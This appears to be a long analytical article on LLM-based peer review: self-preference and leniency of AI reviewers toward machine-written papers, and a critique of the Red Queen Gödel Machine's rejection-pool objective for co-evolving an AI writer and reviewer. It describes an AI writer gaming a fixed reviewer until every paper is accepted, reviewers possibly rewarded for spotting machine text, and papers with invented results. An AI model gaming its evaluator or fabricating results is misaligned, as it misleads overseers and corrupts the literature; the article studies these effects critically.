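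Li and colleagues also looked for the traits that raised the reviewer's scores. The AI-written papers were shorter, used a more varied vocabulary and had fewer subordinate clauses, and papers with these traits scored higher. The correlations are weak (0.28 at most) and come from human and AI papers pooled together. Because the AI papers scored higher, any trait more common in them would correlate with score, even if the trait itself had no effect. Human papers also scored higher after a language model reworded them, which is stronger evidence that writing style affects the score.

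Scores also varied with subject matter. Human papers whose abstracts used many words such as "bias", "risk" and "limitation" scored lower, while AI-written papers with many such words scored higher, perhaps because their abstracts kept a positive tone. About 5% of the human papers were still below the threshold after five rounds of revision. Human reviewers had given these papers middling scores, and ICLR had accepted one of them. Li and colleagues present the word counts as descriptive, not as proof of a cause. If reviewers do give lower scores to papers that report bad news, a penalty on AI-written papers would lower those papers' scores without helping the human authors who report bad news.

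### Real conference records

A January 2026 study used real conference reviews. It covers about 127,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and from ICML, a third large machine-learning conference, in 2025. The ICLR records matter most because the other two conferences keep most rejected papers private.

To detect AI use, the researchers treated the words in each document as a mixture of two sources:

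(1 − α) × P + α × Q

Here P describes how often each word occurs in human-written text, Q describes how often it occurs after a language model paraphrases that text, and α is the share of Q in the mixture. For each document, they computed the α that best fit its words and counted the document as AI-assisted if α was above 0.15. Of the ICLR pairs, 3% involved an AI-assisted paper and 22.5% involved an AI-assisted review. People wrote most of these papers and reviews with some help from AI, whereas those in the simulation were fully generated.

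Detectors of this kind make mistakes. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 other detectors and found that most could not reliably flag individual AI-written reviews without also flagging too many human ones. Random mistakes would put some human reviews in the AI-assisted group and vice versa, making the groups look more alike. They would therefore tend to hide favoritism rather than create a false appearance of it.

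The raw ICLR ratings seemed to show favoritism. The table gives the rating for each combination of reviewer and paper type, relative to a human review of a human-written paper in the same research area, on ICLR's ten-point scale.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 0 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | −0.96 | −0.33 |

AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference seems to be due to the text being machine-written.

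Most of the difference disappears when the researchers compare reviews of the same paper, which holds the paper's quality fixed. Nearly 11,000 ICLR papers had at least one review that was AI-assisted and one that was not. Scores were higher in the AI-assisted reviews, by 0.34 points if the paper was AI-assisted and by 0.24 if it was not. The remaining difference of 0.10 is a quarter of the original and not quite statistically significant.

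They then set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a measure of its quality and compared the ratings in the other reviews. For papers rated 3 or lower in the reserved review, AI-assisted reviews gave ratings 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones. For medium and good papers, the two kinds of review gave nearly the same ratings. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group but only 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited more often from this leniency, which also applied to weak human-written papers. Among AI-assisted reviews of papers rated 5 that disagreed with the conference's decision, 92% had recommended accepting a rejected paper.

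The evidence that no favoritism remains is weaker than the evidence for leniency. The researchers point out that the extra kindness shrinks to a statistically insignificant 0.13 points among accepted papers. But acceptance depends on the ratings under study, so leaving out rejected papers removes much of the variation where a bias could appear. In one of their analyses, borderline papers still receive about 0.5 points of extra kindness. There is almost none in the comparison of reviews of the same paper, but that comparison includes only 131 AI-assisted papers from the borderline range. In the NeurIPS 2025 records, which cover almost entirely accepted papers, the extra kindness is a statistically significant 0.18 points on a six-point scale. These results are all compatible with a modest bias toward AI-assisted text.

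The measure of quality is also a problem because it comes from human reviewers, who may dislike prose that sounds like a chatbot's. If they underrate a good paper for that reason, it counts as weak, and an AI-assisted review that judges it fairly counts as lenient. Human reviewers did not rate AI-assisted papers lower in the strongest group, which is some evidence against a general prejudice. That evidence is limited, though, because a paper needed a high rating from one human reviewer to get into that group.

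### How flat scores imitate favoritism

A person approved each of those AI-assisted reviews. To see what a model does alone, the researchers had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR 2025 papers with a prompt modeled on The AI Scientist's. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, and its scores barely separated weak papers from strong ones. On average, they were 1.62 points higher than human reviewers' scores for human-written papers and 2.25 points higher for AI-assisted papers, an apparent bonus of 0.63 points.

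A reviewer with no preferences can produce such a bonus. Suppose it gives every paper a 6.5 without reading it. If human reviewers give one group of papers an average of 4.9 and another 4.2, its scores are 1.6 points higher than theirs for the first group and 2.3 points higher for the second. It appears to favor the second group by 0.7 points, which is the difference between the two human averages. At ICLR 2025, human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers about 0.9 points lower than other papers in the same area, so a reviewer that gave every paper the same score would have shown a bonus of about 0.9 points, more than GPT-4o did. In three further samples, made up entirely or mostly of accepted papers, GPT-4o's apparent bonus was between −0.04 and 0.03 points.

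GPT-4o's leniency also depended on its task. When the researchers gave it all the reviews of a paper and asked it to act as area chair, it accepted only 44 of 230 papers. ICLR had accepted 107 of the 230, including all 44 that GPT-4o accepted.

Some newer models are better at separating accepted papers from rejected ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 ICLR 2026 submissions in the version the reviewers had seen. GPT-5 gave the accepted papers an average of 7.29 and the rejected ones 6.41. Human reviewers gave them 5.18 and 3.65, so GPT-5 scored accepted papers 2.1 points higher than humans did and rejected papers 2.8 points higher. Two models with public weights, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, gave both groups about 7.9.

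*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three later models on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each gave rejected papers a median score of 4 and accepted papers a median of 6, the same as human reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's medians were 6 and 8. A developer who uses GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore need to correct for much less leniency toward weak work. Neither study compared machine-written with human-written papers, so their results don't show whether self-preference has also faded.

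Flat scoring cannot explain the simulation's result, however, because it can erase the gap between strong and weak papers but not reverse it. In the ICLR records, AI-assisted reviews still rated AI-assisted papers 0.59 points below human-written ones, whereas in the simulation the AI-written papers scored higher. Either they were better, or the reviewer responded to something other than quality, such as their style, their upbeat tone or the neatness of their fabricated results. The small human check is weak evidence that they were not better.

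### What a penalty on machine-written papers would fix

A penalty of the right size can cancel a reviewer's self-preference. But if the reviewer is lenient toward weak papers whether or not AI wrote them, the same penalty targets authorship rather than the leniency.

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 human-written papers, of which 40 are good, and 100 AI-generated papers, of which 10 are good. The reviewer is lenient and has no preference for either kind, accepting 80% of the good papers and 40% of the weak ones. It wrongly accepts 24 human-written papers and 36 AI-generated ones, so it looks biased. This could be corrected in two ways. One reviewer learns to accept AI-generated papers half as often, regardless of quality. Another becomes stricter with all papers, accepting 60% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones.

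| Papers accepted | Human, good (of 40) | Human, weak (of 60) | AI, good (of 10) | AI, weak (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 32 | 24 | 8 | 36 |
| Halves acceptance of AI papers | 32 | 24 | 4 | 18 |
| Stricter with everyone | 24 | 12 | 6 | 18 |

Both changes halve the number of weak AI-generated papers accepted. Under the penalty, only 18% of the accepted AI-generated papers are good (4 of 22), the same share as before (8 of 44). The stricter standard raises that share to 25% and also halves the number of weak human-written papers accepted. However, it rejects ten good papers that were accepted before, eight of them by people, while the penalty rejects four.

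The difference matters even more if the reviewer's verdicts train a writer. For the AI-generated papers, J (the share of good papers accepted minus the share of bad papers accepted) is 0.4 with both the lenient reviewer and the one that is stricter with everyone. The penalty cuts J to 0.2, so the writer gets a weaker signal about which of its papers are good.

A reviewer could also earn a rejection reward less crudely, by raising its bar for AI-generated papers and rejecting the weakest first. Those papers would then fare as they do under the stricter standard, and only weak human papers would escape it. Both kinds of rejection earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one the reviewer learns. Telling them apart would require human judgments of the rejected AI-generated papers.

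## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: how its reward for rejecting is built

Iacob and colleagues designed the rejection reward as part of the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system that improves an AI writer and an automated reviewer together. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Practical versions skip the proof and instead edit the code, test the result and keep what scores well. "Red Queen" comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who proposed in 1973 that species must keep evolving just to keep up with their competitors. He named the idea after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

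*The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a University of Cambridge news article about the work, explains that a program that improves itself against a fixed test stalls once it has learned everything the test can distinguish. Paper writing has no fixed test, only the opinions of reviewers. Iacob and colleagues therefore let the reviewer improve as well, and tried to stop it from drifting by checking it against known human decisions.

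### An archive of programs

The search edits programs and prompts but never changes a language model's weights, the numbers set during training. In the paper-writing run, every call went to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort. The reviewers in this experiment therefore differ only in their instructions and the code around the model.

The archive is a family tree of programs, each containing a writer, a reviewer and an editor (Iacob and colleagues' "meta-agent"). The first program is close to empty. Its reviewer makes a single call to the model, with a short instruction to judge the paper for a top machine-learning conference and return a summary, strengths, weaknesses and a decision. To add a program, the search picks a parent and has the editor modify a copy of it. The editor may rewrite anything in the copy, including its own code, but it cannot change the scoring system.

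The editor can see how earlier programs did on a few training papers and what earlier editors tried. It never sees the validation papers, which determine which programs are kept. The search doesn't use the third set, the test papers.

Between edits, the search tests one program at a time on one task, and each test ends in success or failure. A reviewer succeeds if its decision on a human-written paper matches the conference's. A writer receives the title and abstract of a real paper, writes a matching paper, and succeeds if the current reviewer accepts it. The run had a budget of 12,288 tests. The search adds a program only while the archive holds at most N^0.6 programs, where N is the number of tests so far, which allows about 280 programs by the end.

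In choosing which program to edit next, the search considers a program's descendants as well as the program itself, because a mediocre program sometimes leads to good ones. It computes

CMP = S / (S + F),

where S and F are the successes and failures of the program and all its descendants. (CMP stands for clade metaproductivity, and a clade is an ancestor with all its descendants.) The search doesn't simply take the program with the highest value. For each program, it draws a random success rate that would be plausible given the record, and edits the one with the highest draw. Programs with few tests therefore still get a chance.

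### How one reviewer replaces another

The run is divided into periods. During each period, one frozen reviewer judges the papers of every writer in the archive, so that all writers face the same standard. Meanwhile, the search tests other reviewers from the archive. Each period ends with a checkpoint, where the search compares the frozen reviewer with the others and freezes the one with the best score. If there is a tie, the current frozen reviewer stays.

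Checkpoints come when the number of tests reaches a power of two, so the periods between them keep doubling. The last checkpoint comes after 8,192 tests, and the reviewer chosen then judges the final third of the run.

When a new reviewer takes over, the search deletes every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the papers, and the new reviewer judges them if the search returns to the program that wrote them. Without the deletion, a writer that had scored well with a lenient reviewer would keep its lead under a strict one. In *who evaluates the evaluator*, an informal account of their own work, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report that a new reviewer barely changed the ranking in a control run that kept the old scores. Deletion means that some papers have to be judged again. If the reviewer can change only at checkpoints set at powers of two, the number of old records that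 need judging again is at most twice the budget. If it could change after every test, that number could grow with the square of the budget.

The score used to decide replacements is a cautious estimate of a reviewer's success rate, so a short lucky streak is not enough to win. For a reviewer with S successes and F failures, the score is the fifth percentile of the Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is, given that record. A reviewer that was right about five out of five papers gets 0.61, while one that was right about 84 out of 100 gets 0.77.

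### The anchor

The anchor consists of human-written papers with known decisions, which Iacob and colleagues took from the dataset in *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That dataset has 26,707 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025 and to NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024, collected to predict how often papers would be cited and then revise their text based on those predictions. About half of the papers in this dataset were accepted, a much higher share than at the conferences themselves, because NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper only if its authors agree. The anchor has 100 papers each for training, validation and testing, and half the papers in each set were accepted.

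When a set is split evenly between accepted and rejected papers, plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy. But a reviewer selected on such a set learns to expect half of all submissions to deserve acceptance. Iacob and colleagues complain that this balance rewards lenient reviewers. One reviewer from their run accepted 76% of the test papers that the conference had accepted and rejected 92% of those it had rejected.

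That reviewer's balanced accuracy is 0.84, while the second human committee in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment reached 0.66 when scored against the first. The reviewer may have better judgment, or its test set may contain fewer borderline papers. GPT-5.5 may also have memorized some of the decisions, since the conferences published them along with the papers. Keeping the test papers out of the search doesn't prevent this, because the model may have seen them in its original training. Memorization would matter a great deal for a rejection reward, because a reviewer that recognizes accepted papers can reject anything unfamiliar and lose little on the anchor.

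### The rejection pool

The anchor contains no AI-generated papers, so a reviewer could match every human decision in it and still accept everything the writer produces. Each time a reviewer is replaced, the search therefore builds a new rejection pool from the AI-generated papers that reviewer had accepted. Reviewers in the next period earn reward for rejecting these papers. No pool exists until the first replacement, so that replacement is made without one.

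Every paper in the pool counts as deserving rejection, although no person has judged it. This assumption is defensible for this writer, which starts as a single call to the model with no tools for running experiments. The recorded edits that led to the best writer changed prompts, length and formatting and repaired code, but none added experiments. Any experimental results in its papers are therefore presumably invented, and a conference that knew this would reject the papers. If the writer did real research, the pool would contain some good papers, and the reviewer would be rewarded for rejecting those too.

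The writer works from the titles and abstracts of real APRES papers, so the pool and the anchor cover similar subjects. This makes a reviewer unlikely to recognize the pool papers by topic. It could still recognize them by their style or by anything odd in their invented results.

### The objective

From the second replacement on, the search tries to maximize

Q = p_+ / 2 + p_- / 4 + r_P / 4.

Here p_+ is the share of accepted human papers that the reviewer accepts, p_- is the share of rejected human papers that it rejects, and r_P is the share of the pool of machine-written papers that it rejects. Correct acceptances and correct rejections each contribute up to half of Q. This makes Q the reviewer's balanced accuracy on a set in which the papers that should be rejected are half human and half machine-written.

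The table compares these weights with the more obvious choice of one third each. Of the five reviewers, only the displaced one and the harsher one are real, and the other three are invented. The real reviewers' rates on human papers come from the test papers, but their rejection rates on the pool are assumptions.

| | p_+ | p_- | r_P | Q | Equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced reviewer, repeating its acceptances | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
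| Always accepts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Always rejects | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Harsher reviewer, if it rejects half the pool | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Accepts all human papers, rejects all AI papers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

If the three terms were weighted equally, a reviewer that rejected every paper unread would score 0.67, because two of the terms reward rejection. It would beat the displaced reviewer, which judges human papers quite well. The actual weights remove this bias toward rejection, so a reviewer that always rejects and one that always accepts both score 0.5.

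They do so through a larger penalty for false rejections. With 50 accepted and 50 rejected human papers, each false rejection lowers Q by 0.01 and each false acceptance by 0.005. By the rule described earlier, a reviewer that knows a paper is human-written should therefore accept it if it has at least a one-in-three chance of being good. Under plain accuracy, the threshold would be one in two. A reviewer that knows a paper is machine-written should reject it however likely it is to be good, because accepting a pool paper is never rewarded.

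In the last row, a reviewer that only detects who wrote a paper, without judging its quality, scores 0.75. The harsher reviewer in the row above would have to reject more than 78% of the pool to beat it. The weights protect against blanket rejection but heavily reward telling human and machine text apart. *who evaluates the evaluator* argues that because rejecting everything would hurt a reviewer on the anchor, the search settles on one that holds AI and human papers to a similar standard. Rejecting everything would hurt a reviewer on the anchor, but a similar standard doesn't follow from the objective, which is highest for a reviewer that judges human papers perfectly and rejects every machine-written one.

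### A worked example

The two reviewers with real rates in the table come from the paper-writing run. The displaced reviewer accepted 38 of the 50 good test papers and rejected 46 of the 50 weak ones. It remains in the archive and can compete again. If it repeats its earlier verdicts, it accepts the whole pool, and its score is

0.76 / 2 + 0.92 / 4 + 0 = 0.61.

The harsher reviewer accepted 31 of the good papers and rejected 49 of the weak ones, so it scores

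0.62 / 2 + 0.98 / 4 + r_P / 4 = 0.555 + r_P / 4.

Judged on the anchor alone, the reviewer with an accuracy of 0.80 would lose to the one with 0.84. But it wins if it rejects more than 22% of the pool, so the pool can reverse the choice between two reviewers even without an extreme rejection rate.

A reviewer that is only stricter may or may not clear 22%. If the harsher reviewer applies the same standards as the displaced one but with a higher bar, it accepts only papers that the displaced one also accepted, and rejects 7 of the 38 good papers in that group (18%) and 3 of the 4 weak ones. If the pool papers all resemble the good ones, its rejection rate falls just short of 22%. If about one in sixteen resembles the weak ones, the rate is high enough. Four papers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows that a generally stricter reviewer can win without paying any special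 attention to machine-written text.

The displaced reviewer also competes at a disadvantage, because the pool contains only papers it got "wrong". If both reviewers treated a fresh batch of AI-generated papers just like accepted human papers, the displaced reviewer would win. It would reject 24% of them and score 0.67, while the harsher one would reject 38% and score 0.65. Part of a challenger's advantage on the pool can therefore come from how the search chose the papers. The challenger would face the same disadvantage in a pool built from papers it had accepted.

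This arithmetic simplifies the actual selection. The rates above come from the test papers, but the search chose reviewers on validation papers, using the cautious estimate. That estimate tracks Q only if half of the papers behind it are accepted human papers, a quarter are rejected human papers and a quarter are pool papers, or if the papers are weighted to match those proportions. With 100 anchor papers, the gap of 0.055 between the two reviewers before counting the pool has a standard error of nearly 0.05, if their errors are independent. The break-even point on the validation papers could therefore easily have been 5% or 40% by chance, instead of 22%.

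### Why they wanted a harsher reviewer

In the first version of the paper, Iacob and colleagues explain that they wanted to give the writer "a strong, hard-to-hack signal that grows harsher over time," rather than to pursue accuracy for its own sake. The search's only information about writers comes from the current reviewer's verdicts, which are uninformative once the reviewer accepts everything. In a side experiment with a cheaper model, a reviewer that never changed ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers.

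Iacob and colleagues also believed that accuracy on the anchor favored reviewers that were too lenient with AI-generated papers. The most accurate reviewer was among those that accepted AI-generated papers more readily than human ones, which they attributed to self-preference. They were therefore willing to give up some accuracy on human papers for a reviewer that was stricter with the writer.

This is a reasonable aim for a reviewer whose job is to train a writer, but the objective sets no limit on how much of the writer's work the reviewer should reject. Iacob and colleagues criticize The AI Scientist's reviewing prompt as so harsh that it gives the writer a weak signal, yet Q keeps rising until the reviewer rejects the entire pool. A reviewer that does this by recognizing machine-written text will probably reject the writer's new papers too, and the writer would then fail every test, however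 much it improved. The heavy penalty for false rejections doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to human papers. The scheme therefore works as intended only while reviewers sometimes fail to spot the writer's work.

In *who evaluates the evaluator*, Iacob and colleagues say that an anchor keeps reviewers honest but also confines them to what it can measure. In the longer term, they want it "demoted from target to guardrail" while other objectives drive the improvement. With the present weights, that guardrail is loose. A reviewer that rejected the whole pool and 92% of the weak human papers would score 0.615, beating the displaced reviewer's 0.61, even if it accepted only 27% of the good human papers. A minimum value for p_+ would be a firmer protection, because success on the pool could not then make up for falling below it.

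### Did the pool decide the replacement?

Accounts of the experiment differ on how the pool was used. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, Iacob and colleagues state that they choose which reviewer takes over using only results on the anchor. Rejecting pool papers would then affect only which programs the search favors during a period. The sample code in *who evaluates the evaluator*, from July, also ranks candidates on the anchor alone. In the revised paper, the choice of replacement can itself reward rejecting pool papers, and Q is the objective.

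The revised account describes the reported run better. The main results for the writers are the same in both versions, so the revision appears to correct the description of an existing run rather than report a new one. The first version also contradicts itself. Iacob and colleagues write there that the pool led to the selection of the harsher reviewer's lineage and that this lowered accuracy by construction, but a rule based only on accuracy on the anchor would not build in that loss. The test results also support the revised account, but only weakly, because a difference of four papers in a hundred could be chance.

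An editor had written the harsher reviewer's instructions before the pool existed and before the first replacement, and they had been in the search's archive ever since. The reward only changed which reviewer the search chose.

### What the guarantees cover

Iacob and colleagues prove several results about the search. Within a period, the frozen reviewer gives the search a fixed goal, so the theory of an earlier system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, carries over. The central theorem assumes perfect knowledge of how productive each program's descendants will be. The real search only estimates this from samples, so the theorem describes an ideal version of the search. The theorem also requires that nothing else change during a period, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a provider such as OpenAI could update the model partway through.

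A second result concerns replacements. If the search compares reviewers exactly, on the full validation set, each replacement raises the objective. If every estimate may be off by up to η, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(best candidate) − 2η ≥ Q(incumbent) − 2η.

The factor of two arises because the search may overrate the winner by η and underrate the best candidate by η. With an η of 0.05, the new reviewer could be up to 0.10 worse than the old one. In the table above, the harsher reviewer leads the one it displaced by only 0.07.

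If reviewers are chosen on the anchor alone, the objective stays the same throughout the run, so improvements can add up from one replacement to the next. Each new pool changes the objective, and progress on one pool doesn't carry over to the next. A third reviewer could beat the second on papers the second had accepted, while again accepting the papers that led to the first being replaced, because those are no longer in the pool. Accuracy on the anchor can also fall with every replacement, as long as the gain on the pool is large enough.

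None of the results concerns the quality of the papers. A writer's score is the rate at which the current reviewer accepts its work, and the proofs would hold even if the conferences' decisions had been random. The proofs also don't show whether the search ever finds the best combination of writer and reviewer. Iacob and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the risk that a weak or biased anchor lets reviewers drift.

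## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: what happened to reviewers and writers

After the search ended, Iacob and colleagues tested its reviewers on the 100 human-written test papers, half of which the conferences had accepted. They also had four reviewers judge 100 papers from each of three AI writers. Every reviewer and writer in these tests ran on GPT-5.5.

Two of the reviewers come from the Red Queen run. One is the displaced reviewer, and the other, the pool-selected reviewer, is the harsher one that replaced it with the help of the rejection pool. The main baseline, HGM-H, is the same kind of search with fixed scoring. One HGM-H run evolved a reviewer scored only against the human decisions. Another evolved a writer, with The AI Scientist's reviewing prompt as its fixed judge. DGM-H is the best published reviewer from HyperAgents, an earlier self-improving system built with other models.

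### Errors on human papers

| | Accuracy | Papers accepted (of 100) | False rejections (of 50) | False acceptances (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGM-H | 88% | 45 | about 8.5 | about 3.5 |
| Displaced reviewer | 84% | 42 | 12 | 4 |
| Pool-selected reviewer | 80% | 32 | 19 | 1 |
| DGM-H | 73% | 25 | 26 | 1 |
| The AI Scientist's prompt | 63% | 13 | 37 | 0 |

Iacob and colleagues report only the first two columns of numbers. The error counts can be calculated from them because the test set has 50 papers of each kind. Let g be the number of good papers a reviewer accepts and w the number of weak papers it accepts. For the displaced reviewer, g + w = 42 and g + (50 − w) = 84, so g is 38 and w is 4. For HGM-H, the same equations give g = 41.5 and w = 3.5, which cannot be exact. One unreadable answer about a weak paper would explain the fractions, since the scoring counts unreadable answers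 as wrong.

The fall in accuracy from 84% to 80% is well within sampling error. The pool-selected reviewer accepted seven fewer good papers and three fewer weak ones than the reviewer it replaced, so the two disagreed on at least ten papers. If they disagreed on only those ten, the earlier reviewer was right on seven and the pool-selected one on three. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

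Strictness and judgment can be separated with a model that psychologists use for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a reviewer forms a noisy impression of each paper's quality and accepts the paper if the impression clears a bar. The distance between its average impressions of good and weak papers, measured in units of the noise, is called d′:

d′ = z(share of good papers accepted) − z(share of weak papers accepted),

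where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Moving the bar changes both shares but leaves d′ the same. The displaced reviewer has a d′ of 2.1 and the pool-selected reviewer 2.4. HGM-H also has about 2.4 and DGM-H has 2.0. (The AI Scientist's prompt made no false acceptances, so its d′ has no definite value.) Each figure has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.5, so all four reviewers could have the same judgment and differ only in where they set the bar. On human papers, then, the replacement looks like a move toward general harshness.

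Choosing the stricter reviewer can still make sense. On this balanced test set, the pool-selected reviewer makes seven more false rejections and three fewer false acceptances than the one it displaced, which is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does at least 2.3 times as much damage as a false rejection. But it would be the better filter for a stream of mostly bad papers. If both reviewers' error rates stayed the same, it would make about 5.6 errors on 100 papers of which ten are good, while the displaced reviewer would make about 9.6.

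### The two sets of instructions

The instructions fit this reading. The displaced reviewer's instructions are to judge papers "holistically rather than requiring perfection". It should accept a paper with a coherent contribution and adequate evidence even if the presentation is flawed, and reject an impressively written paper that lacks substantiated experiments.

The pool-selected reviewer instead requires a paper to have a clear and nontrivial contribution, sound methods, adequate comparison with earlier work, and evidence for its claims. It can reject a paper for missing validation, unclear novelty, serious technical gaps or overclaiming. Requiring a paper to meet every condition makes a reviewer strict even if each condition is mild. A good paper with a 90% chance of meeting each of four independent conditions would meet all four only 66% of the time. The pool-selected reviewer accepted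 62% of the good papers.

The passages that Iacob and colleagues quote from the two reviewers' instructions never mention AI authorship. The closest is the last line of the stricter instructions, "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone", but the displaced reviewer's instructions contain a similar warning. GPT-5.5 might still react to machine-written text without being told to, so the instructions alone can't show whether it does.

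### Acceptance of AI-generated papers

Two of the three AI writers come from the Red Queen run. The search found the early writer after using 44.6 million tokens (the units of text by which model providers charge) and the late writer after 221.8 million. The baseline writer comes from HGM-H. The table gives the share of papers that each reviewer accepted. The second column of numbers is derived from the error counts above.

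| | All human papers | Good human papers | Baseline writer | Early writer | Late writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGM-H | 45% | about 83% | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| DGM-H | 25% | 48% | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Pool-selected reviewer | 32% | 62% | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| The AI Scientist's prompt | 13% | 26% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The HGM-H reviewer's over-acceptance, by a factor of 1.42 (64/45) to 1.91 (86/45), motivated the rejection reward. This reviewer accepted the late writer's papers about as readily as human papers that a top conference had accepted.

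A reviewer that is stricter with human papers can still be more lenient with AI-generated ones. DGM-H accepted fewer human papers than the pool-selected reviewer did, but more of the late writer's papers (40% against 31%). With The AI Scientist's prompt, the reviewer was far stricter with AI-generated papers than with human ones, although nobody had rewarded it for rejecting them. GPT-5.5 therefore has no fixed tendency to favor its own papers when it reviews, and its decisions depend heavily on its instructions.

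The pool-selected reviewer is stricter than HGM-H, and especially strict with the late writer's papers. It accepts about 62% of good human papers, compared with 83% for HGM-H, and 31% of the late writer's papers, compared with 86%. In the model behind d′, raising HGM-H's bar enough to explain the drop for human papers would still leave about two thirds of the late writer's papers accepted. The extra drop could come from the papers' style, which would mean that the reviewer penalizes whatever looks machine-written. It could also come from their content, since a reviewer that insists on validation ought to be hard on papers whose writer ran no experiments. The prompt from The AI Scientist produces an even larger extra drop without a rejection pool, so the reward isn't necessarily the cause.

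### Equal acceptance and the word "calibrated"

Iacob and colleagues call the pool-selected reviewer calibrated because it accepts AI-generated and human papers at similar rates, 31% and 32%. Equal acceptance rates are not calibration in the usual sense. They are correct only if the two sets of papers are equally good, and no person judged the AI-generated ones.

One can work out what a given acceptance rate takes for granted. Suppose a reviewer treats AI-generated papers exactly like human papers of the same quality. If it accepts a share a of the AI-generated papers, the share of good papers among them must be

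s = (a − w) / (g − w),

where g and w are now the shares of good and weak human papers that it accepts. For the pool-selected reviewer and the late writer, s is (0.31 − 0.02) / (0.62 − 0.02), or 48%. Its verdicts make sense if about half of the late writer's papers belong at a top conference, as half of the human test papers did. The other reviewers' verdicts on the same 100 papers imply shares of about 104% for HGM-H, 83% for DGM-H and 19% for The AI Scientist's prompt. They cannot all be treating AI-generated papers like human ones.

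The share of the writer's papers that deserve acceptance is probably much lower than 48%, because the writer worked from a title and abstract and presumably invented its results. A few theoretical papers might still deserve acceptance if their proofs were sound. If none of the writer's papers deserved acceptance and the pool-selected reviewer treated them like weak human papers, it would accept about 2% of them.

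There is an argument for a higher figure, although a filter that let these papers through would put invented data into the literature. A reviewer that sees only the manuscript can't know whether the experiments took place, so one could reasonably ask it to judge whether the paper would be good if its results were real. The ideas also come from real submissions, many of which a conference accepted, but credit for them would belong to the people who wrote the abstracts.

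The equality is also fragile. With 100 papers in each set, the true difference behind the 31% and 32% rates could be anything from about 14 points in one direction to 12 in the other. The match is also specific to one reviewer and the two writers from the Red Queen run. That reviewer accepted 10% of the baseline writer's papers, less than a third of its rate for human papers. A better or merely more persuasive writer would break the match.

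Iacob and colleagues claim that the reviewer holds AI and human papers to a similar standard. They also write, in *who evaluates the evaluator*, that it found a "human-versus-machine line" absent from the human decisions. Its verdicts don't show such a line between human papers and the late writer's, because it accepts nearly the same share of both. If it had learned to reject whatever looked machine-written, it would have accepted almost none of the late writer's papers. It accepted 31% of them, which rules out a blanket rejection but not a smaller penalty.

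### What the pool itself contributed

The panel does not include the displaced reviewer, so it cannot directly compare that reviewer's judgments with its successor's on the same AI-generated papers, which is the comparison needed to find out what the replacement changed. It uses HGM-H as the lenient "before" reviewer instead, but HGM-H comes from a different run and has different instructions.

If replacing the reviewer only raised the standard for all papers, both reviewers' verdicts should imply that 48% of the late writer's papers are good. The displaced reviewer accepts 76% of good human papers and 8% of weak ones, so it would then accept about 41% of the late writer's papers. If it accepted 70% or 80% instead, that would show that the new reviewer is harder on AI-generated papers in particular. Running the displaced reviewer on 300 existing papers should cost little, since it is only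 a set of instructions and some code.

A second way to isolate the pool's effect is to run the search without it. Iacob and colleagues did this with Nemotron 3 Super, a cheaper model from NVIDIA, and also switched off other parts of the system. Each run was allowed the same number of tests as the main one. All intervals are 95% intervals.

| | Writer's papers accepted by its own reviewer | Reviewer's accuracy on human papers |
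|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.1% ± 3.5 | 95.0% ± 10.3 |
| Replacement without the pool | 89.5% ± 13.7 | 91.2% ± 7.4 |
| Old scores kept after replacement | 90.0% ± 10.7 | 92.9% ± 10.8 |
| Reviewer never replaced | 100.0% ± 1.7 | 78.2% ± 4.4 |

Only the last row clearly differs from the others. The reviewer in that row was right about 78% of human papers but ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers. Its fair accuracy on human work therefore didn't protect the reviewer against a writer that had adapted to it.

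Replacing the reviewer was enough to avoid this, with or without the pool. The second row's accuracy comes from 52 correct verdicts out of 57, which is too few for the difference between 91.2% and 95.0% to be meaningful. Reviewers chosen with the pool's help were also no harsher toward their own writers. They accepted 90.1% of the papers, compared with 89.5% without the pool, although each run had a different writer and the 89.5% figure is very uncertain.

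Iacob and colleagues conclude that the pool makes little difference during the search and matters mainly when the finished reviewers judge AI-generated text. The ablation doesn't include that later test. It is also a poor guide to the main run, because Nemotron 3 Super has a smaller context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and some reviewers were selected for fixes to unreliable output. Still, it is the only direct comparison of the system with and without the pool, and it provides no evidence that rewarding rejections had any effect.

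In the run that kept old scores, the search brought back a reviewer it had already replaced, then stopped replacing reviewers as outdated scores piled up. Its final figures look no worse than those from the other runs, but the table can distinguish so little that we can conclude little from this about whether deleting scores is useful.

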